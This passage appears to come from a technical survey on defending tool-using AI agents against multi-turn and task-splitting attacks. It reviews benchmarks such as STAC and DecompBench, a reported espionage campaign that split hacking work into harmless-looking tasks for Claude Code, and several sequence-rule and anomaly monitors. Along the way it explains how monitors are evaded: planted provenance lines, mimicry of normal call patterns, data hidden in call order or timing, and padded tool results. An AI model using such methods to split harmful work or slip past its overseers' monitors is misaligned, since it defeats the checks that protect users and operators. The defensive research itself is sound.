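| ToolShield: guidelines learned from past attacks | 68.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits helped most at first but lost most of its advantage by the third turn. ToolShield held up better, though it had learned from attacks in the same environments and might do worse in new ones. On three other models, where ToolShield was not tested, the attacks still succeeded between 74% and 93% of the time by the third turn under every defence tried.

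Giving the planner the exact text of the defence lowered its success rate on the third turn by 7 to 10 percentage points. The planner began trying to argue its way around the defence, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. Without the text, it had continued the conversation toward a last step that looked natural.

The study's 91.2% figure is a poor forecast for a present-day system. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and Li and colleagues leave human checks of its judgments to future work. Each result comes from a single run. A real attacker would have to insert a false history or persuade the agent to carry out the earlier steps. Newer models have also superseded those tested. The study doesn't show how well STAC would evade a dedicated sequence monitor, although other researchers have since replayed STAC's traces through one.

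### One task, several conversations

MT-AgentRisk, another test of such attacks, takes harmful tasks from existing collections and spreads them over several turns. In Li and colleagues' comparison, its attacks succeeded in 53.2% of cases, and their judge rated its requests as harmful-looking in 27.4%. One likely reason some requests looked harmful is that the original tasks were not designed to be split, so some of the pieces still revealed the goal.

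Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built the DecompBench benchmark from tasks meant to be split up. They catalogued 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 attack outlines by hand. They used these to produce 253 harmful tasks, nearly half of which involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A language model then split each task into an average of six subtasks.

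The agent receives each subtask in a new conversation, with no memory of the others, as if the requests came from different accounts. Information passes between subtasks only through changes to files, databases and other parts of the environment. STAC, by contrast, puts the whole attack in one conversation.

To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers showed all 1,522 to three safety classifiers, without the original task or the neighbouring steps. The classifiers rated between 96.5% and 97.3% as harmless. A person who labelled 150 subtasks agreed with each classifier at least 94% of the time. Each classifier flagged roughly 3%, or about 46 subtasks. Even if each flagged subtask belonged to a different task, stopping a task at its first flag would interrupt only about 18% of the 253 tasks.

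The results for the whole task and the split version were very different. In this table, a split task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks:

| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Attack succeeded, whole | Attack succeeded, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
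| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split attacks than the smaller models from the same companies, mostly because they made mistakes in carrying out the work, not because they recognised the danger. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute these mistakes to overthinking. Refusals accounted for the other 32% of GPT-5.6-sol's failures and 26% of Claude Opus 5's. If later models make fewer mistakes without refusing more often, split attacks could succeed more often against them.

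These figures depend less on grading by a model than STAC's do. Fixed rules decided about three-quarters of the checks, for example by looking for a particular row in a database. GPT-4o graded the rest, and a person agreed with its grades on 91% of a sample.

The researchers also ran MT-AgentRisk's 365 tasks on three of the agents. Splitting those tasks raised the success rate from about 30–33% to 45–51%. The increase was smaller than for most models on DecompBench, partly because the agents completed many of the tasks even without splitting.

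An attacker might instead try a model with its safety training removed. Kothamasu and colleagues tested a small Llama model of this kind, and it accepted all 253 whole tasks but completed none. Splitting a task lets an attacker use a more capable model that would refuse the task as a whole.

DecompBench is also a reason for defenders to look for links between tools across separate conversations. If the shop's agent could add notes to an order in one conversation and read them in another, the two tools would form a pair even though no single trace contained both calls. The reviewer should treat shared files, databases and notes as possible links, and the shop should record which account made each change.

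### An espionage campaign in small tasks

Attackers have already used this approach outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

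The attackers divided the operation into small tasks that seemed harmless and didn't tell the model the overall purpose. According to Anthropic's full report, a control program assigned the tasks, tracked progress and combined the results across many sessions. The AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The AI also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work.

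The case shows that attackers split tasks in practice, but not how much the splitting helped, because the group also told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was carrying out defensive tests. Unlike compressing a document, some of the tasks, such as looking for weaknesses in a network, would be suspicious without that story. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details.

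At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, and this sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating the operation's extent and banned accounts as it identified them.

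## Writing rules over sequences of calls

The shop's agent needs both read_record and send_message, so the shop has to control how the agent combines them. The shop can do this with a sequence rule, a policy that permits or refuses a call depending on the calls before it.

### A rule with two states

The simplest sequence rule for the shop forbids the agent from sending a message after it has read a customer's record. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives nearly the same example, a program that may not send anything after reading a file. A security automaton can enforce such a rule by changing state as calls arrive and refusing any call its current state doesn't permit.

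The shop's automaton has two states, "no record read" and "record read". It permits every call in the first state, and a read_record call moves it to the second, where it permits every call except send_message.

Suppose a member of staff has the agent check a voucher, ask a supplier for a delivery date, and then arrange for the courier to leave a customer's parcel with a neighbour:

| Call | State before | Decision | State after |
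|---|---|---|---|
| check_voucher | No record read | Permit | No record read |
| send_message to the supplier | No record read | Permit | No record read |
| read_record for customer 812 | No record read | Permit | Record read |
| check_recipient for the courier's domain | Record read | Permit | Record read |
| send_message to the courier | Record read | Refuse | Record read |

The fifth call is legitimate, so the rule breaks an ordinary delivery task by blocking it. The automaton would also block a message that sent the customer's address to a thief, but it can't distinguish the two cases because its state records only that the agent has read a customer record.

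The rule can also miss leaks. Schneider warns that such a rule works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. For the shop, these include calling any tool that an outside company runs, such as the address formatter.

An automaton can store more information if its state includes variables. For example, a limit of 20 failed voucher checks is a sequence rule whose state is a counter. If the state included the courier's address from the customer's record, the rule could permit messages only to that address, and the fifth call would be allowed.

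### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider considers monitors that see only the steps a program has taken so far and can only stop the program before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens afterward can undo the violation.

| Rule for the shop | Safety property? | Reason |
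|---|---|---|
| No message after reading a record | Yes | The message itself is the violation |
| At most 20 failed voucher checks | Yes | The 21st failure is the violation |
| Every cancelled order eventually brings a refund | No | The refund could still come later |
| Messages reveal nothing about customers' records | No | One run isn't enough to decide |

The last rule concerns information flow, which the monitor cannot check directly. Whether a message reveals something about a record depends on what the agent would have written if the record had been different, and the monitor has only the message it did write. The shop can still prevent such leaks with a stricter rule, such as the ban on all messages after a read, but that rule also blocks some harmless messages.

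A deadline can turn a duty into a safety property. If the agent must issue the refund within ten calls of the cancellation, the monitor can stop the agent before it breaks the rule, though the customer still has no refund. A ten-minute deadline is harder to enforce because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the agent. A more powerful monitor that can insert its own calls could issue the refund.

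Schneider also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step and that the program can't change the monitor's state. For an agent, this means keeping the automaton's state in the harness or a gateway. If the state were stored in the model's context or in a file that the agent can edit, a hijacked agent could reset it.

### A policy for each request

Sapien, the engine that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, can check a call against values that the agent learned earlier in the task. It uses a new policy for each request:

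1. A language model called the generator reads the user's request and the tools' documentation. It sees no emails, web pages or records, so text planted there can't influence the policy.
2. The generator drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of possible faults and corrects it.
3. Sapien converts the policy into an automaton.
4. Before each call, Sapien checks whether the policy permits it at that point. If it does, the call runs and Sapien stores the result for later checks.

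The policy is a regular expression, a notation programmers normally use for patterns of characters. In Sapien, each element is a tool call. The pattern can require one call to follow another, offer a choice between calls or allow a call to repeat. It can also let two subtasks run side by side, with their steps mixed in any order.

For the request "Ask the courier to leave customer 812's parcel with a neighbour", a policy for the shop could look like this:

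```
read_record(id="812")@record . send_message(to=PREDICATE(is_courier))
```

The dot means "then", and `@record` stores the first call and its result under the name "record". The predicate `is_courier` is a short Python function that accepts an address only if it matches the courier's address in the stored record. Under this policy, the agent can read one customer's record and send one message to one courier.

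The policy doesn't restrict the text of the message, so a hijacked agent could still send the courier the customer's purchase history. For such cases, a Sapien policy can have a language model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is only about this delivery. The model receives only the values it needs to answer. Planted text may still make it answer wrongly, but a wrong answer can't loosen the conditions on the tool, the order of calls or the recipient.

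Some requests refer to instructions that the generator hasn't seen. Tiffany and colleagues use the example "Do the tasks on my TODO list", with the address of a web page. The first policy permits only the call that fetches that page, and leaves a gap after it. Once the agent has the page, the generator writes a policy for the tasks listed there, and Sapien inserts it into the gap. If the list says to forward an invoice to the accounting department and email Alice a summary of some notes, the new part permits one forwarded email and one new email, each to a fixed recipient.

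Filling the gap exposes the generator to outside text. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has chosen to delegate to the page, as if its text were part of the request. An attacker who can edit the list could add a task to it.

### Tracking progress when the order is open

Sapien's automaton has to follow an agent that can do things in several valid orders. In one example, the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and reply to a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with a search of the inbox, and the policy doesn't restrict the search terms. When the agent makes its first search, Sapien can't yet tell which subtask it belongs to, so it keeps both interpretations:

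| Call | Interpretations that remain |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | This search was for the invoice, or it was for Bob's question |
| Search for "Acme" | The first search was for the invoice and the second for Bob's question, or the reverse |
| Forward email 9 | The second search was for the invoice, because it returned email 9 from Acme |
| Reply to email 7 | The same one, because the first search returned email 7 from Bob |

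Each interpretation pairs a position in the automaton with a set of stored values. After the second search, both interpretations are at the same position, but they permit different next calls because their stored values differ. Sapien refuses a call only if none of the remaining interpretations permits it.

### Testing the policy without trusting the agent

Security tests often plant an instruction and count how often the agent obeys it. A low count may be due to the defence or to the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues separated the two by assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent. For each attack, they determined whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

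They also made the pessimistic assumptions that every yes-or-no question to a language model got the answer the attacker wanted, and that any gap filled from attacker-controlled text permitted all calls. They trusted the generator only when it worked from the user's request or from text the attacker couldn't change.

An attack failed if the policy forbade a tool the attack needed. It succeeded if the policy permitted the benchmark's own attack sequence, where one existed, or if a second agent found another sequence that the policy permitted. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

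They compared Sapien with a tool allowlist, for which a model chose the permitted tools for each request but set no conditions on their arguments or order. The table shows the share of attacks that each defence ruled out:

| Benchmark | Attacks | Tool allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

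The allowlist did well on AgentDojo because most of those attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Toolathlon included no attacks, so the researchers wrote some that abuse the task's own tools. In one, the agent is compiling interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to mark a rejected candidate as a "strong hire". The shop's leak also abuses the task's own tools, since it uses the same two as a legitimate message to a courier. The Toolathlon result is therefore the better guide to how well Sapien would protect the shop, and about a third of the attacks in that test remained possible.

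More than 80% of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on meaning, which exact conditions can't check. The harm was usually in text that the agent wrote, such as a file or the body of a message. One AgentDojo attack, which accounted for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark, only asks the agent to say a particular sentence, which takes no tool call. On Toolathlon, the other 16% of the remaining attacks were possible because policies were looser than necessary, such as ones that allowed changes anywhere in a folder when the task involved one file.

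With Sapien, agents finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than with no policy, depending on the model. With the allowlist, they finished up to two fewer. Some Sapien policies failed because the generator incorrectly predicted data it didn't have access to. In one case, the policy required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On the full set of 108 Toolathlon tasks, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's.

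The delay may matter more for a customer chat. AgentDojo tasks took an average of 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy, and most of the extra time went into writing the policy. The relative increase was smaller for the longer tasks in Toolathlon, where the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policy templates for similar requests, which would suit a shop whose customers mostly ask for the same few things.

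Sapien also needs tools with a narrow purpose. A condition on send_money can refer to the recipient and amount, but no simple condition can determine what an arbitrary program will do. In the Toolathlon tests, the researchers therefore withheld a tool that runs Python code from every agent, including the unrestricted one.

### Fixed rules in temporal logic

Some rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order, should apply whatever the user asks. A shop can write these rules once and enforce them in every conversation.

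Linear temporal logic is a common notation for such rules. It adds words about order to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version for runs that end, with four main operators:

- "Next p" means that p holds at the next step.
- "Eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step.
- "Always p" means that p holds from now until the end of the run.
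- "p until q" means that q happens at some point and p holds at every step before it.

Written as a formula, the shop's two-state rule is "always (if read_record, then always not send_message)". A program can convert any such formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it, so the shop doesn't have to draw the states. Metric first-order temporal logic, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies to agents, can also express rules about data values and time limits.

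Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent lets a formula refer to counts, such as the number of calls to a tool. The system also distinguishes broken rules from pending ones. For example, a rule that every cancellation must eventually be followed by a refund is pending after a cancellation and broken only if the session ends without the refund. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with FORGE, an earlier system whose policies can require something to have happened before a call but can't require a follow-up. They also criticise Invariant Guardrails, which matches patterns such as one call followed by another, for not checking whether rules conflict.

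Three other systems apply such rules in different ways. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for agents that must follow a written manual. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of rules to score, restrict and train agents.

| System | Form of the rules | Who writes them | Response to a forbidden call |
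|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | Regular expressions with stored values | A model, for each request | Refuses and explains |
| Agent-C | Templates such as Before and After | Developers, or a model working from their policy | Makes the model generate another call |
| MENTOR | Temporal logic, with separate conditions on arguments | Models, from a manual | Refuses and suggests a permitted call |
| AgentLTL | Temporal logic that can refer to data values | Experts in the task | Warns, or ends the run after repeated violations |

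### Agent-C: generating a different call

A Before rule in Agent-C names a call and another that must precede it, with conditions on both. In one example, the agent may look up an order only if it has already identified the user by email and the order exists and belongs to that user. The last two conditions depend on the shop's database, so the agent can't satisfy them just by claiming they are true. An After rule requires a follow-up, such as closing every file the agent opens. The language also has templates for conditions that apply to every call of a tool and for calls that must happen at least once.

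When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and gives the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call before it runs. It can then have an open model generate a new call from the point where the discarded one began, but it has to resend the whole prompt to a commercial model that doesn't expose its word probabilities. After a set number of failures, the agent receives an error message.

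Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline. They used 115 ordinary retail tasks and 50 ordinary airline tasks, plus 17 adversarial tasks for each business in which a user pursued a forbidden goal. In one adversarial task, a customer insisted on a refund to PayPal for an order paid by card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

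| Model and business | Harmful goal reached, without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Ordinary tasks completed within policy, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 29.4% | 0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 11.8% | 0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 3.9% | 0% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 2.0% | 0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Agent-C also followed the policy in 100% of runs, largely because it enforces the same policy that the researchers used to score it. The harm figures are more informative because the researchers listed the malicious actions for each task separately. But with only 17 tasks, a set of rules that let through one attack in ten would still show no harm about one time in six.

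Writing the rules may not need a specialist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retailer's written policy into Agent-C's language, and a small open model completed as many ordinary tasks with those rules as with the hand-written ones. The researchers didn't report an adversarial test of the model-written version. Enforcing rules with Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds with the largest open model tested.

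### MENTOR: suggesting the next step

Anand and colleagues illustrate MENTOR with a company's travel manual. An employee must check the distance before booking, may not fly less than 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the reason is urgent and economy is full. One model translates the manual into temporal logic, with separate conditions for arguments such as the travel class. A second model writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the results of applying the rules, and the models revise their work until the labels and results agree or the process reaches its limit. Agreement is some evidence, but not proof, that the rules match the manual.

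MENTOR then builds a map of the possible situations. In each one, it marks the calls that would break a rule, now or unavoidably later, and the calls that would move the task forward. If the agent tries to book before checking the distance, MENTOR gives it the relevant line of the manual and suggests checking the distance. If the agent asks for business class without a reason, MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. It also stops the agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, up to a fixed number of calls.

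The suggestions address a common failure. When AgentSpec, a system with hand-written rules, blocked a business-class booking without offering an alternative, some agents never booked a flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as its judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row, partly because it had misread the manual.

The researchers ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs followed the manual and completed the task. With GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR raised the success rate from 62% to 77% on company operations tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. The gain was much smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, from 23% to 26%. With Gemma 4, a small open model, the success rate on operations tasks was 51% without a guard, 28% with DynaGuard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR.

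These tests cover honest agents following procedures. An attacker might plant text in free-text tool results to mislead the model that MENTOR uses to interpret them. Anand and colleagues also exclude tasks in which the agent has to talk to people, because MENTOR can't check what the agent tells them.

Like detailed refusals, suggested corrections can leak secrets, so the shop should limit its suggestions to values the agent is already allowed to know.

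### AgentLTL: warning or stopping

AgentLTL's rules can apply to every value of a certain kind in a trace. For example, a rule can require the agent to write back every file it reads. Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of enforcing the rules on seven models, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tasks used artificial arithmetic tools, so every correct procedure was known.

AgentLTL's block-and-warn setting blocks a forbidden call and gives the agent the reason, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. The stricter soft-block setting ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Soft-block reduced it for three, because an agent whose run had ended couldn't correct its mistakes. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average compliance score rose from 0.60 to 0.87 with block-and-warn but fell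 to 0.53 with soft-block.

Block-and-warn is unsuitable for stopping attacks, since a hijacked agent only has to repeat the call. But ending a run can also do harm. If the shop's agent has cancelled an order and the monitor stops the agent before the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Elkoussy and Perez say the right response may be to undo earlier steps or call a person, depending on the task. For the shop, it would be safer to check that the agent can make the refund before permitting the cancellation.

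### Harm within the rules

Sapien assumes the user's request is genuine, so it can't stop a malicious user. Agent-C's rules don't depend on the request, so a rule about who owns an order still applies when the user is malicious. Schneider points out that monitors running together enforce all their rules, so the shop can use both kinds of policy. A fixed rule would limit each customer to their own record, and a policy for each request would limit what planted text could make the agent do with that record.

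Vague requests weaken the second layer. "Handle my inbox" could justify almost any email, so Sapien's policy for it would be broad. Even "reply to Bob" is ambiguous if an attacker called Bob has also written. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that Sapien could ask which Bob the user means before it writes the policy. For the shop, a few well-defined request types, such as changing a delivery or returning an item, would be less ambiguous than free-text requests.

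Permitted calls can also carry hidden information. Suppose a policy lets the agent send a standard notice to 11 suppliers in any order. There are 11!, or about 39.9 million, possible orders, more than the 6,760,000 possible voucher codes. A hijacked agent could therefore encode any voucher code in the order of the notices, and someone who saw when each one arrived could decode it. Pauses between calls can also carry information. Sapien isn't designed to prevent either. The shop's harness could remove both signals by collecting the notices and sending them in alphabetical order at a fixed time, but this would delay them.

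A sequence rule also works only if the monitor stores the state of the sequence between calls. A Sapien policy covers one task, and the shop's two-state automaton would reset to "no record read" in every conversation. If an attacker used an order note to carry a customer's address from one conversation to the next, the automaton would not detect a record read followed by a message in either conversation.

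Keeping one state per account would catch this, but a staff member who had opened one record could never send another message through the agent. Taint tracking is more precise. The harness labels any note the agent writes after reading a record. When the agent reads a labelled note in the next conversation, that conversation's automaton moves directly to the "record read" state.

The same gap exists when one agent reads a record and another sends the message. ContrAgent's rules can refer to one agent reading data that another wrote, but AgentLTL's current rules do not cover coordination between agents. If several copies of a gateway check the calls, they need to share the automaton's state, just as they need to share a counter for rate limits.

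## Measuring what a sequence monitor catches and wrongly stops

A sequence monitor reads the history of an agent's calls and raises an alarm or blocks a call. Its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its benign firing rate is the share of legitimate runs it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor can detect every attack by flagging every run.

### Replaying recorded attacks

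In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues measured both rates without running an agent. They fed traces published by other researchers to MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means a rule can cover every value of some kind, such as every payee. "Metric" means it can set time limits. For example, if a rule requires consent within the 24 hours before a data export, an export 12 hours after consent would pass, and one 48 hours after would raise an alarm.

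The researchers wrote five general rules. Each one requires an approval before a certain kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or a setting

A program sorted the tools into these groups by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names. The table shows how often at least one rule raised an alarm, except that for STAC it counts only alarms on the harmful last step:

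| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 123 | 29.3% |

STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. The AgentDojo runs in the table all came from GPT-4o. With only 123 legitimate runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Across 22 models, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the false-alarm rate from 16.7% to 34.8%.

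Two other monitoring programs flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. This is good evidence that MonPoly applied the rules correctly, but it does not measure how good the rules were. On R-Judge, a collection of records where the harm is often in what the agent says, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

### Why the rules mostly spotted risky tools

The rules should have fired only when an approval was missing, but none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval. Each run has only one user message, which sets the task, so the user cannot approve later steps. Only six of the 483 STAC chains contain a call that looks like an approval. A rule against transfers without approval therefore worked as a ban on transfers, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

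On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of legitimate runs, because both involve moving money. On travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of legitimate runs.

Approvals are common where agents and users talk to each other. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests, users gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't provide a detection rate. To test approval rules, the invented shop would need recordings of its own conversations with test attacks added.

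Errors in sorting the tools also affected the results. The program originally found approvals by looking for "ack", as in "acknowledge", which also matched "slack". Inviting somebody to a Slack workspace therefore counted as an approval and silenced later alarms. Fixing this raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Using hand-made labels for 54 tools raised detection across AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised benign firing from 29.3% to 43.9%.

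### Whether the alarm comes in time

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the only alarm came at the final call, which is early enough to stop the harm only if the monitor checks calls before they run rather than reading the logs afterwards. On STAC, only 11.8% of the chains triggered an alarm before the final call, because the early steps are meant to look harmless.

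Some of the early alarms may have come from a legitimate step in the user's task, because the five rules reacted to risky tools in general. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) use a stricter measure in *StepShield*. Among the harmful runs that a monitor flags, they count those where the first alarm comes at the first harmful step or within three steps after it, so a run flagged before the agent has done anything wrong earns no credit.

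By this measure, a guard with 847 text patterns scored 23%, no better than random timing at 24%. It flagged 86% of harmful runs, but more than three-quarters of its alarms came too early, on harmless code. Detectors that judge the meaning of an action scored about four times as high. Language models generated the test runs from 127 incident patterns, so real logs may be messier.

### Checking where a payee came from

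Temporal logic became more useful when Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule about provenance, which raises an alarm on a transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. The rule allows a transfer to a supplier the user has paid before, but raises an alarm if the account number appears only in the text of an email.

On the banking tasks, this change cut the false alarm rate on benign runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. These figures are for the money rule alone, and the false alarm rates come from only 25 runs, with 11 alarms before the change and six after. In a larger comparison of 700 legitimate banking runs from many models, the provenance rule also reduced false alarms, removing 75 and adding none. A similar rule for email recipients cut the false alarm rate on office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9%.

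But an attacker can write to part of the history that such a rule depends on. The researchers planted one line of text in each attack that the provenance rules had flagged, making the attacker's account or address look like an existing contact. This defeated the check on 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs and 99% of the 203 flagged office runs.

They closed this gap by binding each value to a lookup, so the monitor now trusts a payee only if a lookup the agent actually made returned the name. None of the planted lines worked after this change, and the detection and benign firing rates stayed the same. The weak and strong versions of the rule give identical results on ordinary traces, so a test without an attacker could not have distinguished them.

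The fix doesn't cover an attacker who can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it. In the invented shop, read_record also returns delivery notes written by customers along with the shop's own data, so a genuine lookup would return any address planted in those notes. The shop's monitor should therefore accept a courier's address only from the courier field.

### Twelve fields for the trace

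A monitor can check only what the trace records. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event. The table fills them in for a message asking a courier to leave a parcel with a neighbour:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| timestamp | The time of the call |
| actor | The customer-service agent |
| tool | send_message |
| action | Sending data out |
| object | The order |
| recipient | The courier's address |
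| source | The read_record call that returned the address |
| approval_id | The customer's confirmation of this message |
| session_id | The conversation |
| state_before | Deliver to the door |
| state_after | Leave with a neighbour |
| trust_domain | The shop's own data, as opposed to text from outside |

The examined attack collections record the tool and action, and sometimes the object and recipient. None has real timestamps, records of the state before and after a call, or labels for trusted data. The harness has all twelve values when it runs a call, so recording them takes little extra work. But an approval field stays empty unless the agent stops to ask for approval.

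### When attacks are rare

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 sessions a month and ten of them are abusive. With the detection and benign firing rates from AgentDojo, the five general rules would give

- 10 × 0.701 ≈ 7 true alarms
- 99,990 × 0.293 ≈ 29,297 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 4,200 would point to a real attack. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, they would need nearly 1,000 hours to find seven attacks, and they would still miss three.

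This is the base-rate problem, which Axelsson described for computer intrusion detection in 2000. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on the many harmless sessions produces more alarms than the attacks do. For half of its alarms to be real, the shop's monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 14,000 legitimate sessions. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 43,000 legitimate sessions without a false alarm. Having no false alarms in 123 runs would be compatible with wrongly flagging up to 2.4% of legitimate sessions, or 2,400 a month.

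Published tests tend to hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false in real use, because the tests contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of several detectors they built gave an attacked session a higher score than a harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, that detector would still raise 12 false alarms for each true one.

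The choice of harmless sessions matters almost as much. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of that detector's alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were legitimate sessions chosen to resemble attacks. A vendor's figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the legitimate sessions used to measure it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict an agent's misconduct, sets the rate of harmful cases at 8%. No model it tested both missed few harmful cases and raised mostly correct alarms.

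### Monitors that learn normal behaviour

A defender can record normal behaviour and flag whatever differs from it, instead of writing rules for attacks. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues did this with system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They recorded the short patterns of calls that a program made in normal use. Patterns missing from that record could reveal an intrusion.

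The length of the recorded patterns affects which attacks the monitor catches. Suppose the shop records every group of three consecutive tool calls, and honest customers sometimes check a voucher three times in a row. A thief who makes 9,000 checks in a row produces only this normal pattern, so the monitor raises no alarm. Groups of four would expose this thief, but not one who made some other harmless call after every third check. A simple count of voucher checks is better suited to detecting enumeration.

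In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) showed how an attacker could exploit such gaps. They added system calls with no useful effect to an attack until the whole sequence matched the program's normal behaviour. The shop's leak needs no such disguise, because reading a record and sending a message is already a normal sequence, and only the recipient or the text is wrong.

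Newer monitors therefore also examine the contents of calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured the difference using AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The detectors scored about 0.64 with only the tool names, reply lengths and a numeric code for the arguments. With the text of the arguments and replies, they scored at least 0.89, and the best reached 0.975.

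Those scores came from tasks that the detectors had not seen in training. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the weaker detector's score rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because it had learned to recognise the tasks. Even with unseen tasks, the detectors may partly have learned the style of one language model, because all the attacks came from that model while the harmless sessions came from eight.

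Abbasi and colleagues found that learned detectors also perform poorly with new tools. One detector, which used the order of the calls, wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when its training had covered every tool, but 73.7% when it had covered none. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the rate at 7% or below. For an organization that adds tools every few months, testing a detector on new tools is more informative than its main score.

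No detector the researchers trained on one collection of attacks did better than guessing on another. Within AgentDojo, a simple word-based detector scored 0.996, but it could have done so by recognising five fixed phrases that appear in nearly all of the benchmark's successful attacks and in none of its harmless runs. Some detectors relied on the length of tool results, which an attacker can change. When the researchers lengthened the planted text, the share of attacks that one detector caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't check whether the longer text would still have fooled an agent.

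### Language models as monitors

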